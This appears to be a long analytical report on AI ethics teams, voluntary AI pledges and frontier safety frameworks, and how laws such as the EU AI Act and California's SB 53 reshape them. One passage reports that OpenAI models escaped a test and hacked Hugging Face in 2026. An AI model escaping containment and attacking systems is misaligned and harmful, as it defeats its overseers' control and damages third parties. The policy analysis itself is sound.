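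Because the company had no reliable process, individuals who raised objections did so at their own risk. Their promotions depended on product targets, and an objection could delay a launch. One man, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected that he would one day find a serious problem near a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without protection. Interviewees thought the pressure was worse for staff from marginalised groups, who often felt obliged to speak up. A small minority described a more reliable process, with a compulsory impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee to approve sensitive uses, and they mostly liked it.

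Many people declined to take part in the study, often because of non-disclosure agreements, so the most closely guarded cases are probably missing. The researchers told participants they were interested in barriers and challenges, which encourages accounts of failure. They also asked ten product managers they knew whether their companies had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. This fits the rest of the study, but six replies are far too few to generalise from.

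Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners in the United States between February and July 2023. The practitioners worked at eight companies, five that sold mainly to businesses and three in social media. The researchers did not seek out legal or policy staff. They usefully separated two questions: whether ethics staff had managed to establish their practices, and whether those practices had changed products.

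They found real progress on the first. At the more advanced companies, products had to pass a responsible AI review before release, alongside reviews for privacy, security and accessibility. Senior managers read the documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Some ethics teams had put measures of fairness or toxicity into shared testing tools, so engineers got the results without asking.

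Staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem barely affects the product team, but fixing it may delay the launch or remove something the team wants to sell. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, colleagues told an applied scientist who had joined a major project three months before release, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Elsewhere, managers had a blocklist added across the company before public demonstrations of new products, and it broke other systems.

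Some products did change. On one generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused to give up the feature but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the system. Ethics staff had more say than usual during elections and public unrest, when bad publicity was a greater risk. In one such period, an engineer's emergency fix grew into a broader project on sensitive content. The claim that ethics work becomes compliance work presupposes ethics work of this kind, though the results here were partial and depended on circumstances.

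Ethics staff persuaded product teams by citing legal risk, product quality, or the need to contain a public crisis. Legal risk worked best. One product manager said that if there was no legal risk and fairness would clearly hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Privacy and civil rights laws had already led some companies to create teams for documentation or for fairness in advertising. So even before the AI Act, some of the ethics work that changed products was partly compliance work. A few interviewees said that legal goals had drawn staff away from other concerns, such as explaining systems to their users.

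The title of Ahlawat and colleagues' paper plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version a company can release. They conclude that ethics staff could get proposals approved only when these fitted an existing business or legal reason. But not all the staff wanted more power. Several thought their job was to supply information and that product managers should decide.

Interviews are better evidence for the study's first question than for its second. The researchers cite 12 of the 26 participants for the finding that ethics staff often knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions, so some advice may have had effects that the adviser never heard about. The interviews also took place at a bad time for ethics teams, and several participants lost their jobs shortly before or after being interviewed.

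### The review of 161 studies

Two studies with about 50 interviewees in total could easily be unrepresentative, but the review by Deng and colleagues covers far more people. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew. They then searched four computer science databases by keyword, looked through the first 300 results of each query in several broader databases, and checked both the papers' references and later work citing them until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed AI research based on questioning or observing industry practitioners, which excluded work based only on tools or on case studies without participants.

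The main change they found over time was a shift from individual advocates to formal roles, such as AI ethics specialists, policy analysts and engineers whose job is responsible AI. Documentation has also become more formal. Before 2022 it was often missing or piecemeal, but some practitioners now have it among their performance targets.

This comparison is mostly between different people at different companies, so part of the change could reflect whom researchers chose to interview. One researcher avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people in their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. That is good evidence that attitudes changed, although it doesn't show that products changed.

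More than 120 of the papers report the complaint that companies give ethics work low priority, and it appears in studies from both 2019 and 2025. Ethics staff work to timetables and budgets that product teams set, their teams are understaffed, and many of them burn out. These problems are worst at start-ups, because they are trying to survive.

The figure is best treated as rough, because the reviewers give the same "more than 120" for papers that report a lack of expertise and training. It also doesn't mean that 120 companies neglect the work, since the same large firms may appear in many studies. Still, it fits Ahlawat and colleagues' finding that a company can create ethics roles and procedures and still put product launches first.

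The reviewers count 106 interview studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work, and two were controlled experiments. Almost everything known about company ethics work therefore comes from what practitioners chose to tell researchers. People who care about the subject are probably more willing to talk, and they may exaggerate both their own efforts and their employers' resistance.

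The research is also mostly Western. Deng and colleagues state that about 80% of the papers include participants from the United States, 38% from Britain or the rest of Europe, and only nine papers include anyone from Asia. A later passage gives the American share as 38%, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the Western skew is clear either way. For the AI Act, the limited European evidence is the bigger gap. European practitioners in these studies were consistently more aware of responsible AI, and many traced this to the GDPR, so in Europe, too, the law had shaped ethics work before the Act.

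Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which runs a responsible AI programme, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing. This background could incline them to favour the industry, so their unfavourable finding on priorities is more credible, while their account of growing professionalism deserves a little more caution. Most of the studies they reviewed concern older predictive systems. The reviewers call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and the stakes may produce different problems.

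### What there was to convert

Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, talked to people in industry, activists and scholars, and found considerable variation in how firms used ethics. The first premise of the conversion claim is therefore true of only some companies. Some ethics teams changed products without a legal duty to do so. The interviews suggest that more often they measured and reported a problem but had little say in what happened next.

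Nobody knows how often ethics work succeeded. A 2022 survey of algorithm auditors, which Ali and colleagues cite, found that 80% had made recommendations that the company did not carry out, but this figure doesn't show how many recommendations companies accepted. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that a company could keep a better record by counting how often managers approve product updates that push a bias measure past its limit. Researchers could compare these counts from before and after a legal duty took effect to see whether ethics work had weakened.

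A fair test of the claim that ethics work becomes compliance work has to start from what each company was actually doing before the Act, including what it already did for legal reasons, rather than from an ideal past. Suppose a company tests its hiring software for bias by sex and ethnic origin because the Act requires it, and examines no other ethical question. This looks like a loss compared with the CV team that kept working until it was satisfied, but it is an improvement on the company whose director had never consulted its fairness team. The interviews suggest that the second comparison is the right one for many companies.

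## What happened to voluntary frameworks and pledges

Interviews show how the staff who agree to talk see company ethics. Many companies have also made written promises by adopting a checklist, a management framework or a public pledge. Outsiders can compare these promises with what the companies did next and what the law later required.

### What adopting each one involves

The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) requires the least of a company. The expert group behind the 2019 guidelines published the final list of questions in July 2020, as a document and a web tool. The questions include whether the team has a procedure for avoiding unfair bias and whether a person can stop the system. The ethics lead at the CV-screening firm could work through the list with the data scientists. Nobody outside the firm would see the answers, and a bad answer would not oblige the firm to do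 anything.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings. The CV firm would make named people responsible for AI risk (govern), write down who uses the software and whom it affects (map), test it for bias and errors (measure), and decide what to do about the results (manage). The framework sets no level of acceptable risk, so the firm would have to choose its own. The firm may use only the parts that suit it, and NIST doesn't certify anyone.

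Companies can get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. Such a system includes a written policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, and regular reviews by senior managers. An independent auditor checks the system and returns periodically, so a certificate is worth more to a customer than a self-assessment. But the audit covers how the company manages AI and does not establish, for example, that its CV-screening software treats women fairly. ISO/IEC 42001 is also not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a certificate brings no presumption of conformity with the Act.

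In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model), developing ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and studying risks such as bias. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

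The European Commission's AI Pact is a pledge to prepare for the AI Act before its duties apply. Signatories promise, at a minimum, to adopt an AI governance strategy that works towards compliance, identify which of their systems are likely to be high-risk, and promote AI literacy among staff. These commitments are mostly early compliance work, and a company could meet them all without asking whether its products are ethically acceptable.

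### Who has adopted them

Companies don't register when they use ALTAI or the NIST framework, so any count of users depends on companies' own survey answers. A firm that has only circulated the NIST document and a firm that has rebuilt its testing around it could both truthfully say they use it. Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 are easier to count, but one certificate may cover a whole company or only a single product line. More than 100 companies had signed the AI Pact when the Commission announced the first pledges in September 2024. The signatures show interest in the Act but not what the companies did afterwards.

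The most reliable figures are for frontier safety frameworks. In these documents, developers of the most capable models explain how they will test for and control catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* reported that at least 12 companies had published or announced one, more than half of them that year. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also counted 12 companies in early 2026, including Anthropic.

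At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, according to the trade outlet Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. The count of 12 is not restricted to those companies, so it does not show that 12 of the 16 kept their promise. It is also a count of documents, and a company can publish a framework without following it.

### Grading the White House commitments

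In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the 16 signatories had done what they promised. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using evidence the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point if this evidence showed that it had kept its promise. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

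The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only about five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what companies were doing anyway.

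Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%. Half of them received 100% because they made no audio or image models. The other eight still averaged 84%, higher than for any other commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because just five companies earned any points and none earned all three, so the average could not exceed 21%. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own, and the researchers accept that this commitment did not suit them well.

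One indicator relevant to ethics work covered the companies' promise to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. The researchers looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed, partly because they had made the team's assessments part of the pre-launch process. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models.

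A low score means that outsiders can't confirm that a company kept its promise, though it may still have done so. Companies hadn't promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and they may have good reasons to keep security details private. Those reasons only partly excuse low security scores, because for every security indicator, at least one company published enough to earn the point.

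A high score also has limits, because the researchers credited a company for a step towards a commitment even if its other conduct worked against that commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Readers also can't tell from the scores whether a company acted because of the pledge. Partly so that readers can tell what changed, Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment.

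Grading companies might make them do more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses developers' safety documents, cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Grading would have much less effect on the CV firm, because few people have heard of it.

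### Fifteen professionals in Ireland and Britain

*Trust and Transparency in AI* covers a much wider range of jobs and companies. The researchers wanted to gauge how ready industry was for binding rules, and they measured this against the EU's 2019 guidelines because companies already had some experience with them. They interviewed 15 professionals for an hour each. All the interviewees' employers already relied on AI in their main business, and they ranged from a firm with at most 50 staff to one with over 100,000. The researchers grouped the answers, where they fitted, under the guidelines' seven requirements.

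The answers suggest that industry was not very ready. Twelve of the 15 respondents were worried about bias in AI systems, but six said that nobody tested for it systematically. Tests usually happened because an individual had taken an interest. A senior data analyst said that when a company selects a model's features, staff present the options for trading off bias against profit, and senior managers choose based on their financial targets. The CV team faced the same kind of choice over career breaks, but made it themselves.

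Most interviewees also thought of fairness only as a number to measure in the data or the model, and overlooked how their own decisions about design and use could harm people. This narrow reading of the guidelines can't be blamed on the Act's high-risk duties, which did not yet apply. Five interviewees were confused about what the Act would mean for them, and 11 complained of a lack of AI-specific standards.

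The interviewees expected companies to do the legal minimum. Their experience of certification, mostly under the older information security standard ISO 27001, helps to explain why. Some staff had bonuses that depended on getting the certificate. Auditors, whom the company paid, sometimes discussed their findings with it before writing the official report. The audits checked whether documents existed more than whether they were any good. ISO/IEC 42001 also relies on paid auditors who inspect a management system, so it could develop the same problems, but these interviews are not evidence that it has.

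The researchers found their interviewees through their own professional networks. The interviewees included people in marketing and customer support but no machine learning engineers, who would know best which tests a team ran. Only two of the 15 mentioned the financial pressure on auditors. The study also did not compare companies that had used the EU guidelines with companies that had not, so it can't show whether the guidelines made any difference.

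### How safety frameworks became law

Frontier safety frameworks are the clearest case of a voluntary practice that became a legal duty. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out "if-then" commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. If it couldn't have them ready in time, it would pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic hoped from the start that such policies would inform legislation.

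The AI Act leaves open how providers of the most capable general-purpose models should assess and reduce systemic risks. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to fill the gap, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must meet the underlying duties either way. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code. Providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

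In September 2026 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was not on the list. The safety chapter matters only to providers of the most capable models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers.

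California passed its own law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In the full text, available in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but finds that not all of them reported enough. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it also said the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did.

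A developer covered by SB 53 must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It must describe, among other things, how the company sets its risk thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

The table compares Anthropic's policy before February 2026 with the two sets of rules.

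| | Anthropic's earlier policy | EU Code of Practice, for signatories | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Published by choice | Give the AI Office an unredacted copy | Publish on the company's website |
| Keeping to the framework | Reputation at stake | Assess adherence at least once a year and plan remedies | Comply, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Changing the framework | Anthropic's decision | Record what changed and why, and inform the AI Office | Publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
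| New models | Published safety reports | Report to the AI Office before release, justifying why the risks are acceptable | Publish a report by the day of release, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Risk too high | Pause, unless competitors were going ahead without similar safeguards | Proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable | No duty to stop |

The law made disclosure compulsory where it had been voluntary, so a company can no longer choose to release a model without the report. SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against employees who assess these risks and report a serious danger to the authorities. This would have given some protection to the man who left his AI ethics job because he feared having to blow the whistle without any, but only if his concern had been a catastrophe or a breach of this law, and not, for example, a biased hiring tool.

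A developer's duty to comply with its own framework is limited, because it can replace an inconvenient promise with a weaker one as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also very little for companies of this size. Late amendments had cut it from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee.

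The second of these limits became clear in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The gap seems to come from the law's definitions, which count a loss of control as a reportable incident in its own right only if it causes death or injury. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

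A month later a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) described this as a possible breach of SB 53. Before 2026 the same accusation would have been only about a broken promise. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case under that law. He said in late September that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*), though that remark was not specifically about SB 53.

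By October 2026 New York and Illinois had followed California in enacting laws on safety frameworks and incident reports for the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic split its commitments between two documents. A new Frontier Compliance Framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where the law did not require it. Anthropic also welcomed SB 53 because it would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew.

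Two months later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic openly abandoned its general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Many of the demanding safeguards that Anthropic had previously said it would adopt are now listed as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will follow only under certain conditions.

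Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives as its main reason that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

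Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a statement published the same day. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove it was high either. Governments had acted slowly, and US politics had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for a company to build alone. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

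Anthropic kept part of its old promise. It will still delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or strong evidence that they have all contained the risk and it has not. It keeps its existing safeguards. It also promised a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, and a public list of non-binding safety goals. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

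Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that some now regard any safety commitment from an AI developer as worthless. Williams and Freund were less harsh, though their first reaction was also negative. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it is costly, and a report that the risk is too high would not have the same effect if Anthropic released the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

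Williams and Freund still came round to a more positive view. They had never thought a pause likely, and since 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. This is a reasonable defence of the new policy but a weaker defence of the old one, because Anthropic let people believe for years that the promise was firmer than it was.

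### Did the law raise the promises or lower them?

A new law may turn a company's voluntary pledge into a duty, so that the company can no longer drop it. Or the company may cut the pledge down to what the law requires, which would support the claim that ethics work shrinks to compliance work.

In 2024, AI developers could choose whether to publish a safety framework, report on new models and follow their own published rules. California now legally requires the largest developers to do all three. The EU has comparable requirements, which most of the leading developers meet through the Code of Practice.

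Anthropic's retreat resembles the second but fits it poorly, because the company still promises more than the law requires. SB 53 doesn't require safeguards of any particular strength, and it lets developers send their assessments of internal models to the state in confidence. Anthropic promised to keep specific safeguards and to publish reports that cover its riskier internal models. Its stated reason fits poorly too, because Anthropic said the law required too little of its competitors. A company's own explanation for weakening a promise deserves some suspicion, but this one is consistent with the law, since California has never required anyone to pause.

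The EU comes closer to such a requirement. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic is still committed to proceeding with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. It sets the criteria itself, but it must justify them to the AI Office, and the Code's rule on setting them does not mention what competitors do. On paper, Anthropic's European commitment is now firmer than its voluntary one. How much that matters depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject a company's reasoning.

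SB 53 may have encouraged developers to promise less. A developer that can be fined for breaking its published framework has a reason to put less in it and to keep its more ambitious aims in a separate document. Anthropic's two documents fit that pattern, though the company says it separated them to keep the voluntary policy focused on the most serious risks. No court has yet decided whether SB 53 covers only the document that a company names as its compliance framework. Researchers could test whether the law had this effect by comparing what developers promised in their frameworks before and after January 2026.

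This case gives some support to the second premise of the conversion claim, that legal duties steer work towards what a company can show evidence of. Both sets of rules call for many documents, but only the Code calls for a company to hold back a model. The case gives little support to the fifth premise, that companies drop whatever the law doesn't require. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it would have been pausing alone, and a law that made every developer pause at the same point would have removed that reason.

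## How a legal duty becomes a task inside a company

Few companies publish safety frameworks or make commitments to the White House. In most companies, the AI Act will take effect through small decisions about lists, forms and deadlines, made by people with other work to do. The second premise of the conversion claim is that legal duties steer ethics work towards what a company can show evidence of. If so, these decisions should reflect that.

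A company turns the Act into tasks in roughly eight steps. It lists its AI systems, classifies its own role and each system's risk, and extracts the requirements that apply. It compares these requirements with current practice, assigns them to people and writes them up as engineering tasks. Then it collects evidence and signs off. The order varies, and small firms often merge several steps.

### From a list of systems to a list of requirements

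The inventory is a list of every AI system the company makes or uses. A compliance officer or IT manager typically compiles it from what team leaders report. At the CV-screening firm, it would include the firm's product and perhaps a support chatbot and its engineers' coding assistants.

A system missing from the inventory goes through none of the later steps, and staff may have a reason to leave one off. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (Schrader, Schön and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by the same group of three German organisations, where managers had turned regulatory pressure into internal policies and staff bypassed those policies to keep up their pace. The inventory is also the easiest point at which to ask whether the company should have a system at all, but a form with fields only for name, owner and purpose won't prompt anyone to ask.

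Next, a product manager or lawyer decides whether the company is a provider or a deployer and which risk level applies. This is easy for the CV firm but harder in other cases. Lawo, Neifer and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven AI experts in Germany for *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance*. One described assessing products' likely risk level before the Act was in force, and another had a flowchart for checking whether the Act covered a process. A product manager at a large retail software company expected two companies to reach different answers from the same facts.

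Firms without a lawyer can turn to free online AI Act compliance checkers. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 of these tools and studied 12 in detail. They ran six invented cases, including a provider of CV-screening software, through eight questionnaire tools and analysed the 48 resulting reports. The reports usually gave a risk level and a list of duties, but often didn't establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, although most of the duties depend on this. Their recommendations tended to repeat the law instead of naming a next step or a person to take it. They also covered data governance and fundamental rights impact assessments less well than risk classification. Tao and colleagues warn that users may get "a false sense of compliance". One tool had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026,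 so a mistake in a popular checker could reach many companies.

A system's risk classification determines which legal duties apply to it, but does not establish whether the system is acceptable. A high-risk label can draw attention to a product that nobody had examined. But the company has a financial reason to prefer a lower label, which can end the discussion.

A lawyer or governance officer usually then has to turn the articles into requirements that engineers can follow. This person has a lot of influence over the ethical content, because most engineers will never read the Act. Schrader and colleagues rated all 113 articles for relevance to teams that build software in cycles of two or three weeks, and reduced the most relevant to 12 short items. They found that the Act's technical demands on such teams were mostly indirect and came through documentation and process, which partly supports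 the second premise.

The item for Article 10, which requires providers to examine data for bias, reads: "Data quality is checked and documented continuously within the team." None of the 12 items mentions bias, discrimination or the people whom a system affects. A team could meet the Article 10 item by looking only for duplicates and missing values. The items are deliberately short, and a careful team would go back to the article, but a busy one might not. Ethics work can therefore narrow unintentionally when a legal duty is rewritten as a short item.

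### From requirements to a signature

The people who build the system explain what they already do so that the company can compare it with what the law requires. At the CV firm, this would show that nobody has tested for bias by ethnic origin, which could prompt ethics work the firm had never done. But the spreadsheet has rows only for legal requirements, so it leaves out anything extra the team does, such as phoning rejected applicants.

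Companies in regulated industries may find that they already do most of what the Act requires. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025), by Hacker, Kilian and Costas, draws on 15 interviews and a workshop. A representative of the online bank N26, which took part, said the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German rules on banks' risk management. The procedures may well overlap that much, but banking rules mainly protect the bank from losses, whereas Article 9 of the Act concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank that reuses its old risk form unchanged might overlook what a wrong credit decision does to the applicant.

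Every requirement also needs an owner. Schrader and colleagues interviewed 11 practitioners, mostly managers and coaches of software teams, and eight of them brought up responsibility. They didn't want the company to hand AI compliance to one person and forget about it, but the most common obstacle they named was that nobody was clearly responsible for the work.

Ethical questions are even easier to leave without an owner. A project manager at an industry association told Lawo and colleagues that developers should be involved, but that their job was to follow the law and not "a diffuse understanding of ethics". Several of the experts wanted independent supervisors, not programmers, to settle ethical questions. This is reasonable, but if a company assigns every article to an engineer and assumes that someone else handles the ethics, ethical questions may go unanswered.

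The owner then writes tickets, which are short descriptions of tasks that software teams use to track their work. Many teams also keep a "definition of done", a checklist that each task must meet before it counts as finished. At the CV firm, the checklist might include the 0.8 threshold for women's pass rates. This makes the bias test hard to skip, but it also sets a point at which work on bias can stop. The ethics lead's objection to marking down unemployed applicants isn't tracked unless somebody writes a ticket for it, and the team must then weigh it against features that customers have asked for.

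Closed tickets leave material for the compliance file, such as test reports, logs and diagrams. Having to write down the evidence can improve a decision. A data scientist who has to explain in writing why a ratio of 0.82 is acceptable may decide that it isn't. A template with fields only for the ratio and the threshold won't have this effect. The volume of paperwork may also leave people less time to think. A representative of the forklift manufacturer Jungheinrich, speaking to Hacker and colleagues, preferred registering a system to maintaining "those 20 or 50 required documents", and did not yet know how to keep the documents up to date.

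Finally, someone approves the release. A small legal technology firm in the same study now adds a round of compliance and legal review to each development cycle. At the CV firm, a director would sign the declaration of conformity. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, so the director is making an ethical judgement, knowingly or not. The director sees the file but wasn't at the team's meetings. One data scientist knows that two days' work would remove most of the gap between men and women, but the director will learn this only if somebody has written it down.

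### Ninety minutes at a start-up

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos observed most of these steps from inside a start-up that makes software to support training and work in industrial settings. The company has about ten people in development and related roles, and it was already certified to ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001.

Jarvers, the governance officer, worked from Articles 9 to 15, 50 and 72 and from Annex IV, which lists what technical documentation must contain. After consulting legal scholars about the ambiguous parts, he drew up 14 requirements under six headings: technical documentation, data governance, risk management, transparency, performance evaluation, and human oversight and monitoring. He set aside duties that mainly concerned company leaders or outside assessors, and adapted the rest with the chief technology officer.

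In November 2025 eight staff worked on the list for 90 minutes, the most time management would pay for. They were three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner, who sets the team's priorities. Jarvers presented the requirements, and an outside researcher helped run the session and took notes. Three small groups wrote down what the company already did about each requirement, what the product needed, and what they could do next. The whole group then placed the ideas on a chart by impact and effort. Afterwards the researchers refined the ideas and agreed a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer. The tasks went into the same ticket system as the rest of the development work.

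The researchers found three patterns in how staff related to the requirements. In the first, which they call convergence, a legal duty matches something the team already wants. Their main example is Article 12, on automatic logging. Customers often described errors incompletely, so the developers wanted a record of what the AI had done. Two of them installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records the input and output of each step an AI system takes. The installation took 32 working hours over two days. They got stuck on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more because a customer's deadline was close.

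The team finished in time, and an AI engineer said they could now trace exactly what had happened when a customer reported an error. But the tool did not fully satisfy Article 12, which requires the logs of certain high-risk systems to identify the people who checked the results. The start-up's log identified only the customer's organisation. Identifying individuals would have meant changing how users log in, and might have conflicted with their privacy. Although the legal requirements overlapped with what the developers needed, the developers stopped when their own need was met and time ran out.

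In the second pattern, existing practice met the requirement. Article 50 requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The start-up's chatbot had a name similar to a famous chatbot's, a familiar AI icon and an opening message warning that it could make mistakes. Checking and documenting this took about two hours, and the product didn't change. Staff had also built human oversight into the product because they wanted users to feel they were creating something together with the AI.

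The third pattern is disconnection, where staff did not think that meeting a duty would improve the product. To prepare technical documentation under Article 11, Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the system's architecture with them. This took about eight hours and covered only part of what Annex IV requires. The developers rated the benefit beyond compliance as "negligible" and worried about keeping the diagrams current. They also found formal risk management too rigid, because they already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code.

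Some of the disconnection came from uncertainty. The Act provides for a simplified documentation form for small firms, but the Commission had not published it when the researchers wrote, so detailed work might have been wasted. The start-up also built on other companies' models rather than training its own, and the team struggled to tell what Article 10 required of it. One participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing".

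In a survey straight after the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that AI governance requirements compete with product quality for limited time and resources. Some were also more positive about governance than before, and one now saw it "less like a necessary evil". The survey asked for names, and the colleague who ran the workshop would read the answers, so some participants may have been positive out of politeness. Politeness can't explain the agreement about resources, so that result is more credible.

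The study covered a single firm that had certificates, willing managers and no high-risk product. The researchers followed the work for only eight weeks, and the paper acknowledges that Jarvers had a professional interest in its success. The outside researcher and weekly meetings with Papakyriakopoulos, who had no tie to the company, reduced that problem but couldn't remove it. But the researchers recorded what a team did and how long it took, which studies based only on interviews can't do.

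### Why staff tick boxes

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos trace box-ticking to the question of who benefits from a requirement, which came up in the workshop without their prompting. Staff rated duties as high-impact when they helped users, such as instructions and human oversight, or helped developers, such as logging. They gave low ratings to documentation and formal risk management, which they thought were for auditors and regulators. The researchers argue that developers care about making products work, so they put thought into duties that help with this and treat the rest as box-ticking.

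The researchers argue that legislators should keep duties that only help auditors, because outsiders can't oversee a self-interested company without evidence. They suggest explaining the duties better. A company can tell developers that documenting a system helps them understand and improve it, or that it lets someone else check it. Both reasons are true, but the staff in the workshop responded much better to the first.

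The study gives better evidence of what developers thought of documentation than of how they treated it. In the one documentation task that the researchers tracked, Jarvers took care to get the diagrams right by drawing them with three developers. The risk of box-ticking is an inference from the developers' low opinion of the work. A survey of 11 practitioners by Schrader and colleagues gives that inference some support. The practitioners welcomed items that formalised familiar habits, such as reviewing an AI system's output. The only "strongly disagree" response was about whether teams could feasibly document how AI had influenced their work.

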